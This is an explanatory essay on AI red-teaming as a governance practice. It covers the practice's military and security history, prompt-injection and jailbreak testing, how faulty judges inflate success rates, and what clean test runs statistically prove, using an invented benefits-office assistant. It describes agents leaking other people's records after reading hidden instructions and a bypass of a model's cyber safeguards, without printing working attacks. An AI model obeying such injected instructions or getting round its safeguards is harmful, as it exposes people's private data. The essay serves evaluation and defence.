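# Red-teaming as a governance practice for AI systems

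## What is AI red-teaming, and how did it become part of governance?

Red-teaming means assigning people to attack a system, or to contest the case for using it, before others rely on it. This red team reports its findings to the decision-makers. Armies and intelligence services developed the practice, and computer security specialists adopted it in the 1980s. Since about 2022 it has also become common at companies that build large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt). Governments then began using the term in policy.

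AI red-teaming has no fully settled definition. *STAR* (Weidinger et al., 2024) uses the one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming uses adversarial methods, meaning that the tester deliberately tries to make the system fail, but acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red-teaming (CSET, 2025).

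Some of the confusion about red-teaming arises because a red team can challenge three different things. The first is a model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. The second is a whole system in its setting, which includes the model, the databases and software around it, the staff who work with it and the people whose lives it affects. The third is the argument for deploying the system, including the assumptions that the problem needs AI and that somebody will catch the mistakes. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test can be part of a system that leaks private files through its search function, and a system with no technical flaws can still be the wrong thing to buy.

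### From war games to computer security

In the military, red-teaming means assigning some of a force's own members to act as the enemy and probe its defences (*When Testing AI Tests Us*, 2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military was modelling the Soviet Union. The best-known games of that period took place around the RAND Corporation, a think tank that ran simulations for the US government. According to *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025), consultants and military men spent their weekends there playing either the American side or one of its presumed enemies,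 from the Soviets and the Chinese down to small terrorist cells. They wanted to learn how to calm conflicts that might otherwise end in nuclear war.

The red players in these games supplied an opponent. Arguing against the conclusions of one's own side is a different job with a different ancestry, which usually starts with the Roman Catholic Church's devil's advocate, whose task was to find holes in the case for a nominee. Its modern military version comes from Israel. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Military Intelligence set up a department to dispute its own analysts' assessments. (The "tenth man" who must disagree whenever nine others agree, familiar from the film *World War Z*, is a partly fictional version of this, as Majumdar and colleagues point out.)

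Kobi Michael reviewed a history of that department in *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). The book argues that "red team" is a better name for the department than "devil's advocate". It also proposes judging the department by whether it makes analysts compete over how to read the evidence, not by whether its own assessments turn out right. This standard is rather forgiving, and the book's introduction is by the head of the directorate it studies. Whether arguing a contrary view to order improves anyone's judgement is an empirical question, which the department's survival doesn't answer.

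The United States built something similar after the intelligence failures around the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq war. A school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge assumptions and bring contrary thinking into planning. Its manual has been called both the *Red Team Handbook* and the *Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*, which suggests that the army saw red-teaming as a form of critical thinking.

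Computer security had meanwhile adopted the part of the tradition that involved playing the attacker. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, which protects US government communications, had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report weaknesses for repair. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how the field slowly accepted outsiders, which later mattered for AI. In the 1980s the press and governments treated hackers as criminals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on computer security, and by the early 2010s firms such as Google and Facebook ran bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

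Security professionals distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, which measures how an attacker could exploit a given target. To them, a red team examines the whole organisation, including its procedures and people. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his job was to tell clients they needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models.

### Language models, and the arrival in policy

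*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology, recommended red-teaming for AI but left open the question of how to get organisations to act on the lessons. Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year. Singh and colleagues date the forms in use today to 2022. In February, Google DeepMind introduced automated red-teaming, in which a language model writes test prompts to expose another model's bad behaviour. In April, OpenAI documented expert red-teaming of its image generator, DALL·E 2, in which specialists looked for risks such as bias, harassment and disinformation. In August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported on crowd red-teaming. They asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies, let each worker decide what counted as harmful, and collected the attacks in a dataset.

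Developers turned to red-teaming partly because benchmarks, the usual way to evaluate machine-learning systems, cover very little of what a language model might do. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions, but a language model accepts almost any input and can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming makes up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models.

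AI red-teaming opened to the public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran a contest there in which members of the public tested models from eight major developers for 21 listed vulnerabilities, including factual errors and bias. The White House had announced the developers' participation in May. The organisers later released an open dataset of the conversations that had drawn out harmful content.

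In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this is far from the term's meaning in security, since red-teaming under the order need not concern security or involve an attack. The definition also covers much more than AI models. The order treats a model as one component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI. However, the definition does not obviously cover the case for deploying a system, so a team could satisfy it by testing the system thoroughly without asking whether anyone should use it.

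According to Singh and colleagues, the order also required developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath products like ChatGPT) to share their red-team results, which the government would judge against standards still to be written. Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues, in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), see reassurance as part of red-teaming's appeal, because companies calm the public, investors and governments by announcing that red-teamers have tested a new product. They also note that the government has since rescinded the order. A later order provides for government testing shortly before release. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* describes this testing as voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline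 to take part.

### The complaint that AI narrowed the practice

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits a problem, and that AI companies have reduced it to a search for flaws in models they have already built. In their view, that is too late to ask the most useful questions. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and want red teams to work in all of them. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who stands to gain or lose, and what the system must never be allowed to do. Their scheme still includes testing the model, which they call "micro-level" red-teaming, alongside "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system throughout its life.

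This history is only half right. The war games and the National Security Agency's red teams both simulated an enemy, so attacking a thing to see where it breaks is at least as old a meaning of red-teaming as contesting the reasons for having it. AI developers mostly inherited the security meaning. The complaint doesn't depend on the history, though. If most exercises test only the model, the system around it and the argument for deploying it go unexamined.

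Singh and colleagues also want red-teaming to cover the conditions under which people build and use a model, but their support isn't fully independent, because their report comes partly from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, to which Majumdar and Pendleton belong. CSET's workshop provides more independent evidence. It found that most exercises test individual models in isolation, understandably, because testers have limited time. Singh and colleagues found another reason in their interviews. Developers of general-purpose models often don't know what their customers will use the models for, so they can hardly red-team those uses.

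An organisation that deploys AI, by contrast, has little say over the model, but it knows the use, the staff and the people affected, and it can still decide not to go ahead. It can therefore answer the macro-level questions. Majumdar and colleagues admit that security practices may not transfer to AI as well as they hope, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend so heavily on their social setting.

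### Claims, threat models and safety cases

A decision-maker learns almost nothing from the statement "We red-teamed it" because it leaves out what the team was trying to show. Feffer and colleagues propose questions to settle before an exercise begins, including which artifact the team is evaluating, what threat model the exercise probes, what specific vulnerability the team is looking for, and what criteria will determine success.

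A claim here is a statement about a deployment that is specific enough for evidence to count for or against it. "The assistant never shows one applicant's file to another" is a claim, because a single disclosure would refute it. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to qualify, since hardly any observation would force someone who believed it to give it up.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what access, skill and resources, and for what purpose. How much a test result matters depends on the threat model. An attack that needs an administrator's password matters a great deal if the worry is a dishonest employee, but very little if it is a member of the public. Some harms, such as a mistake in a routine letter, involve no attacker, and the security tradition is less helpful for these. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

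A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is made up of claims that, if all true, are meant to show that the deployment is acceptable. This makes it a natural target for a red team contesting the deployment, which can attack a claim, its evidence, or the step from the claims to the conclusion.

### An invented example: the benefits office

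Suppose a city benefits office wants an AI assistant. The assistant would read an applicant's case file, including documents the applicant has uploaded, and draft a letter stating what the person is entitled to. A caseworker would read and approve each letter before it goes out. The office already has an old version of the assistant to compare with the new one it proposes to use. Its case for going ahead rests on four claims:

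- Claim A: instructions hidden in an uploaded document cannot make the assistant reveal another person's file.
- Claim B: fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 states a wrong entitlement.
- Claim C: the new version resists attack better than the old one.
- Claim D: caseworkers catch wrong letters before posting them.

Claim A concerns what security people call prompt injection, an attack that passes off malicious input as a legitimate request. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the user's material in the same space, so it can treat text in the material as an instruction. The threat model assumes an attacker who can submit a document but has no access to the office's network, and who wants, say, a former partner's address. But the claim is about the system more than the model. If the surrounding software let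 the assistant open only the applicant's own file, hidden text could not make it fetch another, however readily the model followed instructions in that text.

Claim B doesn't involve an attacker. It gives a rate, so one wrong letter doesn't refute it, and it doesn't cover who gets the wrong letters or how wrong they are. Claim C compares two versions, and it could be true even if both are easy to attack.

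Claim D is about people, so prompting the assistant cannot test it. It is also loosely worded. Taken literally, it would be refuted by one missed letter, but the office probably means that caseworkers catch most wrong letters, and a red team should make the office say how many. The number matters because the share of posted letters that are wrong depends on both B and D. It is roughly the share drafted wrong multiplied by the share of those that caseworkers miss. If the assistant got 1 letter in 1,000 wrong and caseworkers missed half of the wrong ones, about 1 posted letter in 2,000 would misstate somebody's entitlement. The miss rate in this calculation has to be the rate for the assistant's mistakes, which may read more smoothly than the ones caseworkers are used to catching.

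Even if all four claims were true, the office might not need the assistant. The letters may be slow because the files arrive incomplete, in which case faster drafting would help very little. Majumdar and colleagues would want a red team to ask whether the assistant is needed at inception, before the office spends its money.

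## What does a successful attack establish?

Suppose a tester uploads a payslip containing hidden instructions, and the benefits office's assistant drafts a letter that includes another applicant's address. Claim A was that hidden instructions cannot cause this, so Claim A is false. It would be false even if a thousand earlier documents had no effect, because "cannot" covers every document anyone might upload.

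Even a simple program has more possible paths than anybody can run, so a series of passed tests supports a prediction about the untested paths but never a guarantee. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) borrow this point from software testing in *Security practices in AI development*. Red-teaming is therefore strongest when it produces a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of it an "existence proof". The team shows that a bad behaviour exists, often one that nobody had thought of, without trying to measure anything.

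After the address leaks, the office still doesn't know whether the trick works with one document in two or one in ten thousand, whether it could expose a whole medical history, or how much skill it takes. The office also doesn't know what the attacker gained. The assistant broke its rule, but someone who could have looked up the address in a public register is hardly better off.

### The bypass that took Fable 5 off the market

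A dispute in June 2026 was almost entirely about that last question. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a language model with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it that got past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

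Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed that it gave anyone anything new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker did not need to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, gave it some outside support. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. But she got the report from Anthropic, so she isn't a fully independent check. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government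 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for such bypasses. It scores how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A zero on the first item ends the scoring. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Since the model's behaviour is the same in both cases, a finding needs a dated record of what existing tools could do, as well as a description of what the model did.

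### What makes a finding sound

All of that assumes the finding is correct. Before acting on a reported failure, a decision-maker should look for the following:

- The exact version and settings. Anthropic says that its updated safeguards block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, so a finding about Fable 5 in early June may not hold for Fable 5 in July. Settings matter as well. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed a set of attacks against the model Kimi K2. About 30% worked when the model reasoned step by step before acting, and 35% when it did not.
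- Reproduction, with a count. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack can work once and fail an hour later. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the very models they had beaten, many failed. A failed rerun doesn't cancel the first result, but "it worked in 6 of 10 reruns" is far more useful than "it worked".
- Criteria from before the test. A tester who sees the output first can always decide that it was bad enough to count.
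- Scoring by somebody other than the attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on Fable 5 and an older Claude model, and every apparent success got a second, independent judgement. This weeds out false successes. It does nothing about real ones that the first scorer missed.
- A baseline. For the office, that means knowing what the assistant does with the same payslip when the hidden text is absent. If it leaks the address anyway, the fault is real but the explanation is wrong, and a filter for hidden instructions won't fix it.

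### How a faulty judge creates false findings

The scoring of attacks deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A large exercise produces too many replies for people to read, so testers use a judge, usually another AI model, to score them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares such judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. One judge was a classifier, a model trained only for this task. It caught 97% of the replies that people considered harmful, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The study also tested three general chat models instructed to grade the replies. They raised fewer false alarms on the whole, but the share of harmful replies they caught ranged from 6% to 65%.

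If 400 of 1,000 replies were harmful, and those error rates held, the classifier would count about 467 successful attacks and the weakest chat model fewer than 30.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. Call the true success rate α. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is then:

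reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If no attack works, α is zero and the reported success rate equals the judge's false positive rate (FPR). A judge that wrongly flags 4% of failed attacks will then report about 40 successes in 1,000 attempts. As real successes become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the reported ones.

Some false successes are easy to foresee. For example, an assistant under attack might invent an address that looks just like a leaked one. A judge that sees only the assistant's reply can't tell the two apart without a log of the files the assistant opened. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program checked for the forbidden action itself in 39 of the 41 scenarios. Where the organisers used an AI judge, it scored the visible reply.

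The criteria can also be wrong, and even a judge that applies them perfectly won't fix that. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts on political activities from a large study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models. By their reading of OpenAI's policy at the time, answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, so the model could answer yes without doing it.

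A judge that did well in one test is also not safe to reuse in the next. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges get less reliable when the attacks, the target model or the data change. A new attack with a record success rate may have got past the model's safeguards more often, or it may just have fooled the judge more often.

### When every system fails

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran what was then, by its own account, the largest public red-teaming competition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several leading developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The targets were agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching a database or making a purchase. The organisers built 44 simulated scenarios and ran them on 22 models. In one scenario, the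 agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and firm instructions to open only the current user's. The attacker had to get it to reveal another patient's record.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers had targeted. AI judges scored the entries, and competitors could appeal to human experts. Appeals were probably better at correcting wrongful rejections than wrongful successes, since competitors had no reason to appeal against a success. Still, the rate of judging error would have to be enormous for any of these models to have been unbreakable.

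A test that every model fails gives a buyer little help in choosing between them. If good and bad models alike break under that much effort, the failure of a 23rd model is no reason to avoid it. The result is much more informative about the whole class. Anyone who now proposes to rely on an agent's own obedience to keep files private is choosing a safeguard that failed in all 22 models tested. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their later results and recommend defences in the surrounding system, such as limits on what the agent can do. For the office, that again supports a software limit on which files the assistant can open.

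Attackers who typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.1% for those who hid instructions in material the agent would read. For breaches of confidentiality, the figures were 7.8% and 29.8%. The payslip attack uses hidden instructions, so the office should worry more about its upload page than its chat window.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single try elicited 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 tries elicited nearly all of them for most models. However, these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so someone starting from scratch would take longer.

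Dziemian and colleagues report a follow-up competition that showed the differences between models more clearly. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, using only hidden instructions, and an attack usually had to escape the user's notice as well. Attackers broke every model again, but that result hides a seventeenfold difference in success rate between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They elicited 13 of the 37 target behaviours from Opus and all 37 from Gemini.

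The organisers warn against treating these rates as a measure of a model's security in real use. Their attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages outsiders seldom have. But even a 0.5% rate is worrying for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day.

The competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers planned new scenarios for each round because old attacks become outdated as models and defences change. This keeps the test relevant, but a model with a lower rate than last year's may have faced harder opponents or easier scenarios.

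### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparisons between attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors care about these results because of what they suggest about future patients. The survival rate in the trial is an estimate of the rate among all patients who might get the treatment, a quantity called the estimand. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but red teams often don't specify what it estimates.

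To make this precise, they propose a probabilistic threat model, which adds probabilities to the usual description of an attacker. It has three parts. The first is the true success criteria, meaning the ruling an ideal expert would give on each reply, which any actual judge only approximates. The second is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful things attackers ask for and how often. The third is the conditions, including the attacker's method, access and resources.

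Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities they are meant to estimate. It would not make sense, for example, to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate. The test prompts have to resemble the attacks that the claim is about, and the judge has to apply the true criteria for success.

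In a well-known paper, researchers reported that their jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. The comparison was unfair because they generated 392 replies to each prompt for their own method and picked out the most promising, but generated only one reply per prompt for the rival. With 392 tries, a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

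If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 4% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has a 1 − 0.96^25, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Both percentages are accurate, but the 4% figure is the better guide if each attacker gets a single try, and the 64% figure is better if attackers can keep uploading documents.

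The 64% figure assumes that every attack has the same 4% chance of success. The average would also be 4% if 1 document in 25 always worked and the other 24 never did, but then sending each document 25 times would still succeed for only 4% of them. If an attacker repeats the same document, 64% is the highest success rate possible with a 4% average, and the true rate depends on how unevenly the chances are spread. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 64%.

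Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in an experiment. They put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 different settings and drew 49 replies per prompt under each. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choice more random. At higher temperatures many prompts became less likely to work, but more of them went from no chance of working to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

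They then asked how much of a jailbreak's success comes from repeated attempts. They gave the smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain harmful prompts, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. By their count, 83% of the prompts worked at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had succeeded 88% of the time on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The researchers admit that the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different judges. Llama 2 is also an old model, and the percentages may be very different for newer ones, but a jailbreak still needs to be compared with repeating the plain prompt.

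An attack success rate can depend on what counts as an attempt. In the second Gray Swan competition, people could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

### Claim C: 12% against 4%

The office's Claim C is that the new version of the assistant resists attack better than the old one. In testing, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the old version and 4% against the new one. But the two tests used different prompts and different judges, so these figures, though accurate for each test, are only weak evidence for Claim C.

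The judges alone could explain the gap. Suppose both versions are equally easy to attack, with a true success rate of 5%, and put some plausible error rates into the formula:

| | Old version's test | New version's test |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 5% |
| Real successes the judge recognises | 90% | 60% |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 8% | 1% |
| Reported success rate | 12% | 4% |

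These error rates are invented, but real judges have differed more sharply. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Using one judge for both versions would help, but the comparison could still be biased, since a judge can make more mistakes on one version's style of writing than on the other's. Testing more documents would reduce the random error in each rate but not the judges' bias.

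Comparing two versions of a model can also mislead if they faced different prompts. If the old version faced the harder set, the new one may look more resistant only because its test was easier. Replaying the attacks that beat the old version against the new one is likely to make the new version look more resistant than it is. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had beaten a weak model often failed against stronger ones. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although people had found other ways to break Opus.

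A fair test of Claim C would give attackers the same time and budget to develop fresh attacks on each version. Every attack would then be tried on both versions, with the same settings and number of tries. The documents should resemble what applicants can actually upload. The office could have people label a sample of replies from each version without knowing which version wrote them, then compare their labels with the judge's to see how often the judge errs on each version. It could then use the formula to correct the two versions' rates before comparing them.

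## What does it mean when a red team finds nothing?

Suppose the benefits office has people check 3,000 of the assistant's draft letters against the case files, and every letter states the right entitlement. Testers call this a null result because they looked for failures and found none. It doesn't prove Claim B, that fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 is wrong, but it is some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence is mostly a matter of arithmetic, which the office can do before anyone checks a letter.

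### The highest rate that a clean run leaves open

If every letter has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that n letters are all right is (1 − p)^n. If 1 letter in 100 were wrong, a run of 3,000 right letters would be practically impossible. If 1 in 10,000 were wrong, such a run would happen about 74% of the time. So the clean run rules out high error rates but not low ones.

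By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 10%.

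For the office, the approximate bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, and the exact formula gives 0.0998%. The letters therefore barely support Claim B at the usual 95% level. A single wrong letter would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. The result also depends on the checkers noticing every wrong letter. If they notice only 80%, the bound on the true error rate is 0.125%, and the test no longer supports the claim.

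The 3,000 letters show only that the error rate is unlikely to be higher than 1 in 1,000. This bound is easy to mistake for an estimate, but the letters give no reason to think the rate is that high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds out of caution can backfire when they go into further calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. If the office multiplied its bound on wrong drafts by a similar bound on the share that caseworkers miss, the product would be more pessimistic than "95% confident" suggests, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together.

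### How far should a clean result shift the odds?

A bound doesn't show how much the test should increase the office's trust in the assistant. Kaur (2026) offers a way to calculate this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so it is easy to check.

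The method compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and fails at a rate p1, or it is acceptable and fails at some lower rate p0. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For n independent tests without a failure, it is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the earlier odds were even and the ratio is 0.1, the new odds are 1 to 10. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

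Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that estimate to about 44%. The evidence is weak because both kinds of model would probably have passed, and it gets weaker as the failures get rarer.

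Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean tests a given shift requires. These figures assume that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one:

| Failure rate of an unsafe system | Tests to halve the odds | Tests to cut the odds tenfold | Tests to cut them a hundredfold | Tests that an unsafe system has under a 5% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
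| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

How big a shift to demand depends on what a wrong decision would cost, a question for the deployment decision itself.

The eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most are big enough to reliably catch failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but all are far too small to do so for failures that happen once in 10,000. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

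Testing may not be able to rule out very rare failures. If 100,000 tests is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a failure rarer than about 1 in 72,000 exists. Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger test sets for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. Developers can partly get around the limit by having the judge also count borderline replies, which are more common and so take fewer tests to rule out. For example, the office could log every attempt by the assistant to open a stranger's file, including attempts that the software blocks. It would learn more from finding no attempts than from finding no leaks, although Claim A is not quite about attempts.

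### The assumption about what counts as acceptable

Most of the numbers in that table rest on the assumption that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one. Kaur chose this ratio because safety reports most often claim to have cut failures by 50%. With r for the ratio p0/p1, the number of clean tests needed is roughly

n ≈ ln(shift) / [p1 × (1 − r)]

where a tenfold shift, for example, means ln(10), or about 2.3. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenfold shift takes 4,602 tests when r is a half. It takes only about 2,560 when an acceptable system fails a tenth as often, and about 23,000 when it fails nine-tenths as often. Only the last column of the table escapes this, because it considers the unsafe system alone.

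How much the office's 3,000 clean letters show also depends on the error rate it would accept. Suppose that an unsafe assistant gets 1 letter in 1,000 wrong. If the office would accept 1 in 2,000, the clean letters cut the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of 4.5. If it would accept only 1 in 10,000, the factor is about 15, because the two error rates are further apart and so easier to distinguish. If it would accept 9 in 10,000, the factor is 1.35. The office should therefore decide what it would accept before the checking starts, or somebody will be tempted to pick the most flattering ratio afterwards.

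Finding no difference between two models is also a null result, and usually a weaker one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the number in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A red team that runs AdvBench on two models and reports that they are equally safe may well have missed a twofold difference in failure rate.

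### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur's most surprising result is that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single failure. For n tests, the two carry equal weight when the unsafe failure rate is about

ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)]

With 520 prompts and r at a half, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 1 in 750. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate and weaker below it. Kaur emphasises that at a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

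The calculation is correct but less striking than it sounds. At that rate, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one between two and three times. A model that fails only once has done better than either hypothesis predicts, so that result counts in its favour, and a clean result is only slightly better. Kaur notes that a single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below twice the crossing rate, which here means below 1 in 375. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the unsafe rate lies between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

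The imbalance reverses for rarer failures. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000, one failure in 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence as none. Even then, one failure can at most double the odds that the model is unsafe, because the unsafe model fails only twice as often as the acceptable one. This comparison applies only to claims about rates, so a single leaked file would still refute Claim A.

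### Letters that go wrong together

The arithmetic so far depends on the tests being independent, which they rarely are in practice. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, so a model that handles one variation well will probably handle others from the same template well too.

Suppose the office's 3,000 letters came in 120 batches of 25, each batch dealing with one benefit and one type of household. If the assistant misreads the rule for that combination, many letters in the batch will be wrong at once. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of tests by the design effect:

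design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the size of a batch and ρ is the correlation within it, from 0 (the letters go wrong independently) to 1 (they are all right or all wrong together). If m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 letters then provide as much evidence as about 882 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%.

Kaur calls this correction a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies from batch to batch. With the office's numbers, that model gives a bound of about 0.2%. On either calculation, the 3,000 letters no longer support Claim B, and the office would need between 6,000 and 10,000 clean ones. If the letters in a batch were always right or wrong together, the office would in effect have run only 120 tests, and the bound would be 2.5%.

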